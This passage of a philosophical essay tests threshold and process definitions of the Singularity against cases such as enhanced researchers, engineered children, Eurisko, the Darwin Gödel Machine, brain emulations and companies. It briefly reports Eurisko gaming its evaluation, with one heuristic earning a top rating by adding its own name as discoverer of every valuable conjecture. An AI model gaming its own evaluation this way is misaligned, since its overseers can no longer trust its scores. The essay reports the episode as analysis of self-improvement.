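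The first child to grow up from such a series might cross the threshold by a wide margin. The process definition would still not count her case, because embryos can't think and so no improved mind does any of the improving. Each round builds on earlier gains, but the same staff run every round with the same equipment, and the intelligence added in the ninth round doesn't help them carry out the tenth.

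Treating the laboratory and its embryos as one self may not rescue the case, because that self doesn't get better at solving problems until some of the embryos have grown into people, and by then the whole series may have finished.

### When the child becomes a geneticist

Suppose the engineered girl gives up the violin for genetics. In her twenties, she finds a gene-editing method that no unenhanced colleague would have found, and uses it to engineer children who grow up smarter than she is. Some of them join the laboratory and engineer a next generation smarter than themselves.

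If the "self" in self-improvement has to be one mind, the geneticist's case still isn't self-improvement. Other people gave her her only gain in intelligence before she was born, and she is no smarter at sixty than at thirty. The process definition does count her case if the self can be a lineage, but only from the second gain, which she makes herself.

The case against treating the lineage as a self is that its members are separate people. The geneticist's successors don't have her memories and may not share her aims. They needn't be related to her, because she could engineer other people's children. Each must also learn everything from infancy, whereas a new version of a program can start with what its predecessor stored.

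However, a rule that the same mind must survive would exclude a program that designs a better program and is then switched off, which many people would call the standard case of recursive self-improvement. In both the human and software lineages, each improver is better at improving because of an earlier gain. That seems to be the right condition, and comparing an improver with an unenhanced colleague can test for it here too. If the colleague would have engineered equally intelligent children, the lineage is not improving itself, even if every generation is smarter than the last.

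Hsu describes a larger loop of this kind. Better human minds would invent better methods of machine learning, which would make it easier to improve human DNA, which would create better minds. The self that improves would have to include both the people and the computers, since a gain in either can lead to a gain in the other.

A human lineage also depends on what its members choose to do. Ishii lists the children's autonomy among the reasons why selected embryos may not grow up as their parents hope. If each engineered child had a 5% chance of choosing to work on the next generation, and there were only one child per generation, the chance of three in a row doing so would be one in 8,000. With a hundred children per generation, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99% in each generation. The process would therefore be much more likely to continue in a large population than in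 a single family.

### Forty points a century

Suppose each generation of the lineage takes 25 years and gains 10 points, or 40 points a century. A lineage that started 60 points below the most intelligent living person would need 150 years to catch up. Increasing the gains would make little difference at first. If each gain were 1.1 times the one before, the total after a century would be 10 + 11 + 12.1 + 13.3, or about 46 points.

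The bare process definition counts this lineage because it sets no minimum speed. The Flynn effect is a reason to doubt that verdict. In many countries, IQ scores rose by roughly 3 points a decade during much of the twentieth century. That rate is equivalent to 30 points a century, not far short of the engineered lineage, yet hardly anyone called it a Singularity. However, test scores may have risen faster than intelligence, and nobody has shown that higher scorers used their advantage to raise scores further.

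Still, 40 points in a century is a very large change. If the whole population gained that much and the points were IQ points on today's scale, the average person at the end of the century would score higher than more than 99% of people now. Someone who lived to eighty would see a rise of 32 points. The lineage might well be fast enough to meet Erden's requirement that the human condition change within a timeframe relevant to one life.

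David Pearce, a philosopher who expects a "biointelligence explosion", disagrees. He describes almost exactly this lineage, in which engineered people design still more capable people, and expects it to lead eventually to superintelligence. He accepts the lineage as self-improvement and calls the result "a momentous discontinuity". But he denies that it would be a "Biosingularity", solely because he thinks the gains would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

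Pearce's version of the intelligence explosion doesn't require waiting for children to grow up. He expects adults to edit their own genes, first one at a time, then in clusters, and eventually by the hundred. They would use AI to repeatedly simulate and adjust each change before trying it on themselves. He also expects them to grow new brain cells and enlarge their skulls to make room. Because genetic changes last, unlike the effects of short-acting drugs, they could build on one another, and the improved person could look for the next edit. This is the case of the self-enhancing researcher, with gene editing in place of drugs and implants, so the process definition can count it without treating several generations as one self.

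It is doubtful that this would be fast. Pearce himself says that proper trials in animals as long-lived as humans would take decades, and might be impossible because nearly everyone is genetically unique. He expects people to go ahead anyway, with home kits and better software. But if genetic differences make trials uninformative, they also make it hard to learn from another person's self-experiment. Each person would have to rely on simulations, which would also need data. If it took ten years to check whether an edit had worked, each round of editing in adults would be only fifteen years shorter than a 25-year generation.

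The table shows whether each definition counts the researcher and the child, assuming no minimum speed or margin. It also assumes that a lineage can count as a self.

| Case | Threshold definition | Process definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher enhances herself repeatedly but stays within the human range | No | Yes, from the second round |
| Researcher enhances herself repeatedly and passes everyone | Yes, when she passes them | Yes, from the second round |
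| Engineered child surpasses everyone and becomes a violinist | Yes, when her abilities mature | No |
| Engineered child surpasses everyone and uses her extra intelligence to engineer smarter children | Yes, when her abilities mature | Yes, from the gain she makes; no if the self must be one mind |
| Engineered child surpasses everyone and does genetics that an ordinary colleague could have done | Yes, when her abilities mature | No |
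| Child from iterated embryo selection surpasses everyone and does no research | Yes, when her abilities mature | No |
| Natural genius surpasses everyone and does no research | No | No |

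## Machines, emulated people and institutions as test cases

Engineers might copy a machine, run it at a thousand times its normal speed, or replace a faulty piece of its reasoning overnight, none of which anyone can do to a person today. A company can replace all of its members and continue to operate. These cases test parts of the two definitions that the cases of the researcher and the engineered child do not test. In all these cases, "human level" means the level of the best unaided specialist in each ability, so an intelligence is above human level only if it beats every one of those specialists.

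### A superhuman machine that never improves machines

Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that beats the best specialist at everything, including AI research. Its owners use it to diagnose patients, draft contracts and design bridges. They never let it work on software or chips, and nobody uses its design to build a better machine.

The machine meets the threshold definition on the day it is finished, but it doesn't meet the process definition, because nobody uses the gain in intelligence to produce a further gain. The violinist also meets only the threshold definition, but she changed nothing outside one orchestra, whereas this machine could put most doctors and lawyers out of work.

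In a message reproduced in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims: technology will plausibly create superhuman intelligence, and progress will then take forms that people understand less well than past advances. A superhuman machine doctor seems to satisfy both, even if it never improves any machine. Hanson concluded that Vinge's views about the speed of change were not part of his concept. But Vinge also listed three outcomes for planning purposes: no recognisable singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. The machine doctor doesn't fit this list well, because a superhuman mind exists but no takeoff follows.

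Keeping the machine away from other machines isn't enough on its own to prevent a Singularity defined as a process. If the machine invented a drug that made people more intelligent, one gain in intelligence would have led to another, and a lineage that can include both machines and people would count as improving itself. The owners would also have to watch what the machine learns on the job, because getting better at learning, unlike getting better at diagnosis, could be recursive even if nobody asked for it.

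The process definition says "uses" rather than "could use", so it doesn't count a machine that is able to improve machines but doesn't. One could object that this ability is what matters, since Good's argument was about what such a machine could design. But "could use" would also count the violinist, who could have studied genetics, and the definition would then apply even when nobody had started the process.

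(There is a small puzzle about how anyone would know that the machine beats the best AI researchers. A good test would ask it to design a better machine, and a good answer would be such a design. The owners would have to mark the answer and then destroy it.)

### Eurisko

A program can also improve itself while staying far below human level at almost everything. The best-known early example is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed from 1976 onwards. It grew out of AM, his program for discovering mathematical concepts by making small changes to code. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM seemed to bring superintelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians followed. AM could not invent good new *heuristics* (rules of thumb about what is worth trying) for the topics it reached. Lenat built Eurisko to invent them, as he describes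 in *EURISKO* (1983).

Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so one heuristic could examine and rewrite another. It could also add new kinds of entry to the format and change some of its own code. For instance, after finding that one test of equality was a faster special case of another, it substituted one for the other in its own functions. Most of these changes were useless or caused bugs, but a few helped. Eurisko could also rewrite the control code that decided what to work on next, but this always caused bugs. One new heuristic received almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture, so Lenat eventually added a small core of code that Eurisko could not modify.

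Eurisko's most famous success was in *Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which players design a fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleet won the American national tournament in 1981. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships, while Eurisko had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small weapons. A typical first exchange sank 5 enemy ships and 15 of Eurisko's, leaving 15 against 81. The organisers changed the rules to block its tactics, and it won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships.

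Lenat said that these tricks were mostly loopholes. In one, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship fought on as before. Every morning Lenat went through the results and deleted rules he thought were bad. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* says that the program discovered its own design principles "with some help from its inventor". A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* thinks that Lenat himself probably won the tournament, and that Eurisko only saved him tedious calculation.

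The victories themselves show little recursion. Learning that small ships beat large ones doesn't help a program find better heuristics in general. Eurisko did find in 1981 that the best choice was usually nearly, but not quite, extreme, and this helped it design the next year's fleet, but that was still an improvement at one game.

A less famous episode is a better example. Eurisko loosened the condition of one heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or". The new version's condition was met more often, but the heuristic was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against ever making that change in a heuristic's condition, became permanent. It changed how the program made later heuristics, so this improvement was recursive, though very small.

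Eurisko never took off. Lenat described representation as the main difficulty. When each heuristic was a long piece of code, changing it nearly always produced nonsense. After he split the code into labelled pieces averaging 3 lines instead of 60, many changes made sense, but the program then needed a new kind of label for about every seven heuristics it found. Yudkowsky gave a more general explanation in a 1999 message about a simpler program that had also failed to take off. He argued that a limited set of heuristics can achieve only a limited set of improvements, and that after making them the program may work faster but can't improve in qualitatively new ways.

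Lenat seems to have decided that Eurisko lacked general knowledge. According to LessWrong, he originally began Cyc to supply it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion Magic* complained that Yudkowsky had speculated about why Eurisko slowed to a halt while ignoring Lenat's own theory. Outsiders could not easily determine why it stopped, because the source code did not come to light until after Lenat's death in 2023.

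### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only when it could prove the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system does the following:

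1. It picks a "parent" from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, and archives it if it can still edit code.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a multi-language test, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. But the language model and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed the same.

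A comparison run in which the original agent made all the changes, however good its offspring became, provides evidence that the improvement was recursive. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The improved agents did better than the original at making further improvements. This is the same test as comparing the self-enhancing researcher with an unenhanced colleague.

But they were better only at improving coding agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took agents that a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine had developed for judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, and asked them to build a program to grade answers to difficult mathematics problems. Fifty attempts produced almost no improvement. *Hyperagents* traces the limitation to a handwritten step that specified what each agent should improve. The system could get better at improving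 itself only because editing its own code was a coding task, and getting better at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not have improved its programming.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a successor, DGM-Hyperagents, that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to make improvements. It did about as well as the original at coding, going from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot. It also improved at other tasks, such as predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, where its score rose from 0 to 0.71. The most relevant result for the process definition came from the mathematics grading test, in which agents that had developed their improvement procedures on papers and robots produced much better graders within 50 attempts, while the starting agent produced almost none.

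That is close to a direct measurement of improvement in the ability to improve. But the first grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the later gain may have come from fixing the format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other successors change how the system chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it estimates an agent's potential for self-improvement from the combined results of that agent's whole line of descent. This estimate suits the process definition better than the agent's own score does, since an agent that programs well may be poor at self-improvement.

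| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eurisko | Heuristics, kinds of entry, parts of its own code | A small protected core |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | The language model, the tests, the choice of parents, the step that wrote instructions for improvement |
| DGM-Hyperagents | Tools, working methods and the improvement procedure | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

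None of the three comes near the threshold. Each meets the process definition if improvement at a few tasks is enough, but not if general intelligence has to improve. The two recent systems do most of their reasoning with a language model that doesn't get smarter, so their gains resemble those of Engelbart's team, which improved its tools but not its members' intelligence.

### An emulated brain at a thousand times normal speed

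Suppose researchers scan an able engineer's brain and build a computer model detailed enough to think exactly as she does. Nobody can do this yet. If the emulation ran a thousand times faster than her brain, it could do the thinking of a forty-year career in about two weeks. In a conversation, it would have the equivalent of nearly 17 minutes to consider each second of the other person's speech.

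In 1998 Vinge wrote that an emulated person would have only "weak superhumanity", his term for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He thought emulated people would not become much greater "within themselves", although to the outside world they would be superhuman in a sense.

The emulation could do ten years of study in a new field in under four days, so it would probably beat specialists in many fields on timed tests. One might object that this advantage is only speed, and that a fair test of intelligence should have no time limit.

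But nobody can work on a problem for 300 years. The emulation could do that much work in under four months, if it stayed sane and remembered what it had done. It might therefore solve problems that no unaided person could, however long they were given. This seems a good reason to count speed as part of intelligence, at least for long problems.

But speed helps only with problems that the engineer would eventually have solved. If an idea requires holding more in mind at once than a human brain can, extra centuries may make no difference, just as a dog's mind run at high speed, in Vinge's example, might never reach a human insight. Someone with no ear for verse could also practice for 300 years and still write bad poems. So even if speed counts, the emulation probably doesn't beat the best specialist in *every* ability. Experiments would also hold the engineer back, because a one-week laboratory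 test would feel like 19 years.

If the emulation only designs bridges, it doesn't meet the process definition. The case changes if it works on emulation, for example by designing faster computers to run on. Hanson quoted an illustration of Yudkowsky's in which researchers who run on computers need two years to double the speed of computers. At double speed, they do the next two years of thinking in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three. The total is

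2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 4 years,

at which point the speed becomes infinite. An emulation that starts at a thousand times normal speed would make the first doubling in 17.5 hours and reach infinity after 35.

This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling instead takes *g* times as much thinking as the last, it takes *g*/2 times as much calendar time. With *g* = 1.5, the series still finishes in a finite time, 70 hours. With *g* = 2, every doubling takes 17.5 hours, and with a larger *g*, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Manufacturing matters even more, because if each new computer took three months to build, speed could never double more often than every three months, however fast the emulation thought.

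Hanson objected that doubling the number of computer researchers would probably not halve the time it takes to double computer speeds. This objection is weaker against faster researchers than against more of them, because a faster researcher can also speed up steps that must be done in order. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it plausible as it stood.

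Whether faster hardware makes this recursive self-improvement depends on how the gain is measured. Sunehag measures it by the work needed for the next improvement. If work means the number of computing steps, a faster emulation needs as many as before, so speed alone does not count as a recursive gain. Yampolskiy, however, counts a system that engineers faster hardware for itself as recursively self-improving.

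The emulation could avoid this dispute by improving how it thinks, perhaps by enlarging its working memory. It would then be like the self-enhancing researcher, but it could also try each change on a copy and use an unmodified copy as the ideal unenhanced colleague for comparison.

### Companies and the scientific community

A thousand copies of the engineer running at normal speed would do as much thinking in a year as the single fast emulation. They would also closely resemble a company, which is a kind of institution that already exists.

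In September 1998, Doug Bailey asked on the extropians' email list, "Are we SIs?", meaning superintelligences. Damien Sullivan replied in a message headed "Singularity: been there, done that", arguing that in a sense we are. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. A chief executive's consciousness isn't superhuman, he wrote, but her decisions rest on a superhuman amount of earlier processing. Language, money, writing and law had let people form large, long-lived firms that could modify themselves. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments went, the Singularity had "happened already", which fits the threshold definition, or else we are in it, which fits the process definition.

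Yudkowsky replied the next day by separating two meanings. A "Horizon" is a change in the usual speed of progress, such as those brought by agriculture, printing and industry. "Transcendence" is when superintelligences remake the world. He placed companies firmly in the first category, even though they can do some things that individuals can't, and wanted to keep "superintelligence" for something much greater than human. He thought the main difference was speed. Even a mind no smarter than an ordinary company could make a year of technological progress every few hours if it ran a thousand times faster.

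This reply adds two conditions, a large margin and a high speed. Companies meet the margin condition at some tasks, such as building airliners, where a company is enormously better than any individual. This is still true if we divide the company's abilities by the number of its employees, since the same people working separately would build no airliners. The speed condition does exclude today's companies, but it would also exclude a slow machine that was far more intelligent than anyone.

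Requiring an intelligence to beat the best specialist in every ability works better. Some tasks, such as writing a sonnet, are best done by one person alone. A company that hires the best poet only equals her, and if it gives the sonnet to a committee, it will probably do worse. Science as a whole can also do no better on such tasks than its best member. Institutions therefore fail this strict version of the threshold definition, but they pass if beating specialists in most important abilities is enough.

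One could also rule out companies by requiring a single mind, but this would exclude two of Vinge's own routes to the Singularity, in which networks wake up together with their users or people merge closely with computers. It could also exclude a large group of cooperating AI systems. A more principled condition might be that some of the intelligence's thoughts are beyond any individual human. The company that makes the 747 would fail this condition if somebody understands each part of the plane, even though nobody understands the whole. However, the fast emulation would fail it too, and companies may already meet it when they rely on computer calculations that nobody can follow.

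Institutions are even harder to exclude under the process definition. Sullivan described how engineers use one chip to design a faster one, which then helps them design the next. He doubted that they could build current chips without the previous ones, at least within two years. If he was right, the engineers and their computers together are using earlier gains to make further gains. Sullivan expected this growth to be exponential but saw no reason for it to be explosive, and the process definition by itself doesn't require explosive growth.

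Limiting outside help doesn't exclude science, because scientists are part of the system that improves itself. A minimum speed would exclude slow institutions, and Sunehag's test would exclude those that need more and more work to make comparable advances, but a fast institution that found each improvement easier than the last would still count. So neither definition can exclude institutions on its own. The threshold definition can exclude them by setting a strict human level, while the process definition needs an extra condition.

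The verdicts below use the strict human level, set no minimum speed, and assume that a lineage or an institution can count as a self.

| Case | Threshold definition | Process definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman machine that nobody uses to improve any mind | Yes | No |
| Eurisko | No | Yes for a few tasks; no if general intelligence must improve |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | Yes for coding; no if general intelligence must improve |
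| DGM-Hyperagents | No | Yes for several tasks; no if general intelligence must improve |
| Fast emulation that designs bridges | Probably not, even if speed counts as intelligence | No |
| Fast emulation that designs faster computers for itself | Probably not, even if speed counts as intelligence | Yes if speed counts as intelligence; otherwise no |
| Fast emulation that repeatedly improves its own thinking | Yes, if it comes to surpass every specialist | Yes, from the second round |
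| Company or scientific community | No; yes if beating specialists in most abilities is enough | Yes, while it uses earlier gains to make further ones |

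## Definitions that combine a threshold with a process

The threshold and process definitions cover almost the same cases for anyone who expects the first intelligence above human level to start improving itself at once. Philosophers sometimes illustrate this kind of overlap by supposing that every creature with a heart also has kidneys. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would then pick out the same animals but differ in meaning, and nobody would have to choose between the phrases until someone found an animal with only one of the organs. The violinist and the machine doctor are hypothetical cases that meet only one of the two definitions of the Singularity.

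Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with the threshold, asking what happens when machines become more intelligent than humans. He reports the view that an explosion will follow, as each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, and he calls this explosion the "singularity". In a later reply to commentators, he defined the singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", which is a process with an endpoint. Whether one can safely treat the threshold and the process as the same thing depends on Good's argument linking them.

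### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's passage is only three sentences long. Written out in full, the argument needs seven steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Each machine could design one better than itself.
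5. The machines will actually do so.
6. Their gains will add up to a great deal.
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good stated the definition, the remark about design, the claim that the machine could design better ones, and the conclusion. He seems to have thought the other steps of the argument too obvious to mention. In his abstract, he states flatly that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

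Chalmers supplies the reasoning needed to conclude that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one better than itself. If humans designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. It can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. Its successor is an even better designer, so the successor can design a machine better than the best its own maker could design, and so on.

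Good's argument works as long as a more intelligent designer can always design something more intelligent, but it sets no minimum size for each gain. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the previous one, every machine would design a better one, but none would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that certainty in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or the machines run short of an essential input.

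The other gap is between "could" and "would". The machine doctor could design better machines, but its owners never let it.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers takes more care over both gaps. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he sets about as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. (Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, heard the argument as a talk and complained in a piece for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers would not define these terms. The paper does define them.) He then argues:

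- There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
- So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of the subject.

Chalmers relies on two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

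The step to AI+ requires what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time but isn't extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Genetic engineering might make it extendible, and the violinist's geneticists presumably have such a method. Machine learning is probably extendible, but brain emulation isn't obviously so, because beyond some point a more accurate copy of an engineer's brain is no more intelligent than the engineer.

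The last step quantifies Good's argument. Let δ be the amount by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator. If each system creates another that exceeds it by at least δ, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. Chalmers notes that adding a fixed amount repeatedly may not be enough, and suggests treating δ as a ratio. With a ratio of 1.1, and superintelligence set at a hundred times the starting level, the series takes 49 generations. The argument then depends on the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

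A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It may be a disaster such as a nuclear war, active prevention, or a lack of motivation, for instance if AI+ systems realise that creating their own successors isn't in their interests. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. He lists other possible obstacles that are not defeaters: intelligence might have a limit near the human level, returns might diminish, or the capacity that grows might have little to do with the capacities people care about. He thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to stop the series.

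### Where the link breaks

An intelligence can start the process without having crossed the threshold. A system might beat everybody at AI research but be bad at negotiating and writing novels. It could build a successor that is better at research and slightly better at everything else, and the successor could do the same. If human level means the level of the best specialist in every ability, the process is under way from the second round, perhaps decades before any system crosses the threshold. Chalmers says that the recursive path could in principle begin far below human level, though he isn't sure that any such system exists.

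In a more awkward variant, only research ability takes off. Chalmers points out that a self-amplifying capacity such as programming might explode without improving another capacity that people care about, such as making peace. Cunningham and colleagues likewise separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. They find it plausible that progress could accelerate only on tasks where success is easy to verify, including much of coding and mathematics. A process definition that requires general intelligence to improve wouldn't count such narrow progress as a Singularity, and neither would any threshold that requires a broad range of abilities.

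Crossing the threshold isn't enough to start a lasting process either, even if everybody wants one. Cunningham and colleagues give a precise reason. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a system to a given standard. Past discoveries affect the pace of new ones directly, and they also affect it by making AI more capable, which helps the research. Each effect has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another causes. The percentage growth of *A* speeds up, without any growth in outside inputs, only if

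(direct effect of *A* on discovery) + (effect of *A* on capability) × (effect of capability on discovery) > 1.

With made-up values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7, and percentage growth slows as the technology improves. The total corresponds to *p* in the growth model for the process definition. To reach 1, the effect of capability on discovery would have to rise from 0.8 to 1.4. The condition doesn't refer to human level, so an AI that beat every specialist could still have a total of 0.7 and slowing percentage growth.

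### Thorstad's objections to the growth premise

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the longest attack on the claim that the gains add up. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that artificial agents will come close to human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and he argues that no one has given good reasons to expect it.

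The claim is extraordinary because such growth is rare, so it requires a lot of evidence. Past acceleration is weak evidence. For example, world population once seemed to be growing along a curve that reached infinity in 2026.

Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in who works on them, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it.

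A single bottleneck can limit how much faster a whole program becomes. If designers can speed up without limit the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time, but cannot speed up the rest, the whole program becomes at most ten times faster.

**Physics and resources set limits.** Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and factories for making them cost billions.

**Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware.** The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in performance.

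Thorstad also examines Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, which is that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing couldn't have done what he did. Both objections seem right.

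There is a good reply to the objection that ideas become harder to find. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* sets the evidence of falling research productivity against an argument by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who hold that explosive growth can survive diminishing returns if the returns diminish slowly enough. AI progress can increase the number of researchers as well as the difficulty of the problems. Suppose that percentage growth is proportional to *N*/*A*^β, where *N* is the amount of research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5, quadrupling *A* halves what a fixed team achieves. But if better technology also quadruples the effective number of AI researchers, growth is 4 × ½, or twice as fast as before. With β = 1.5, it is 4 × ⅛, or half as fast. Research productivity falls in both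 cases, so evidence that it falls doesn't settle whether growth can be explosive. That depends on how quickly productivity falls compared with how much research effort each improvement adds.

The comparison between hardware and performance is weaker than it looks, at least for chess and Go. A 400-point lead in Elo means odds of ten to one, so steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers raises the general problem against his own argument, noting that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. Until somebody justifies a particular scale, this objection gives little support to either side.

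The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a more capable AI can earn money to pay for more computers, so it may relieve some shortages. But building factories and running experiments takes time, and a program's slowest part stays slow until someone improves it.

Thorstad doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, and he accepts that proportionality may have held at some moments in the history of AI. His objections therefore apply to definitions that require a long period of runaway self-improvement. A short burst of self-improvement, or a single mind slightly above human level, could occur even if all his objections are correct.

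### Requiring several features together

One solution is to require every feature a Singularity is supposed to have. After years of comparing accounts, the computer scientist Amnon Eden concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all the careful ones share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity (a turning point in human history). He and his co-authors had earlier left superintelligence out of their definition because they took it to be implied. Thorstad follows the earlier scheme, in which a hypothesis names a quantity and predicts that its accelerating growth will lead to a discontinuity. He has to add that the quantity is intelligence, because if it were economic output, the definition wouldn't mention minds at all.

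Eden's list doesn't require any intelligence to improve itself, because the thing that accelerates may be intelligence, computation per dollar or the economy. Eden counts both artificial minds and enhanced people, and complains that using one word for both has caused "endless confusion".

In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood defines the Singularity by four elements: it is an unprecedented break in human history, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans trigger it, it lasts at most perhaps a decade once it starts, and nobody can foresee its outcome. The definition doesn't include self-improvement. Wood thinks self-improvement is very likely, and describes how people with better brain implants could design better implants, but he puts it in his account of how the Singularity might arrive.

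Definitions with many requirements count fewer cases. The self-enhancing researcher and the engineered child can never meet Wood's definition because neither is an AI. A machine that surpassed everyone and transformed the world over fifteen years would probably exceed Wood's time limit. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson expects acceleration and minds beyond ours, but denies that their arrival would be more important than earlier steps in cosmic evolution. By Eden's definition, Chaisson therefore expects no Singularity, although he and Eden might predict the same machines in the same year.

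### A threshold followed by a process

A simpler combination defines the Singularity as the arrival of an intelligence above human level, followed by continuing self-improvement. This definition excludes the violinist and the machine doctor, as most people would want.

Combining a threshold with a process also makes the date of the Singularity depend on later events. If the machine doctor treats patients for forty years and new owners then set it to designing machines, it is unclear whether the Singularity happened when its makers finished it or forty years later. Historians accept dates that depend on later events. They say the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, although nobody at the time could have known it would last thirty years.

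The word "followed" is a bigger problem because it excludes the researcher, whose process was running long before she passed everyone. A better definition of the Singularity is *the first time that an intelligence above human level uses an earlier gain in intelligence to make a further one*. We can then date the Singularity without knowing what happens later, and it doesn't matter whether the threshold or the process came first. A researcher whose gains shrink by a tenth each time passes everyone in the ninth round and meets this definition in the tenth. The engineered child meets it when she uses her extra intelligence to engineer someone smarter.

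But one further gain, however tiny, is enough. The definition says nothing about whether the process has any future.

### The self-sustaining point

The remaining fix bases the threshold on the process of improvement rather than on a level of intelligence, so it needs no human standard. It defines the Singularity as the point at which improvement becomes self-sustaining, meaning that each later round yields at least as large a gain as the round before without more outside help.

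The definition must still require that the improver uses its gains. Otherwise iterated embryo selection would qualify whenever its gains held steady.

Whether a process counts as self-sustaining also depends heavily on how one measures gains. With rounds of equal length, a process with *p* = 0.5 in the growth model is past the self-sustaining point from the start if one counts gains in points, but keeping percentage gains level requires *p* = 1. Cunningham and colleagues' "self-sustaining acceleration" is stricter still, because it requires percentage growth to rise, so *p* must be greater than 1.

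A lineage can also pass the point and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a system takes two processes of 50 hours each, and AI speeds up only one. The total can fall from 100 hours towards 50, perhaps faster and faster for a while, but efficiency cannot more than double unless AI also speeds up the other process. Anyone using this definition must therefore specify how many rounds have to pass before the point counts as the Singularity, or accept that there may be several Singularities.

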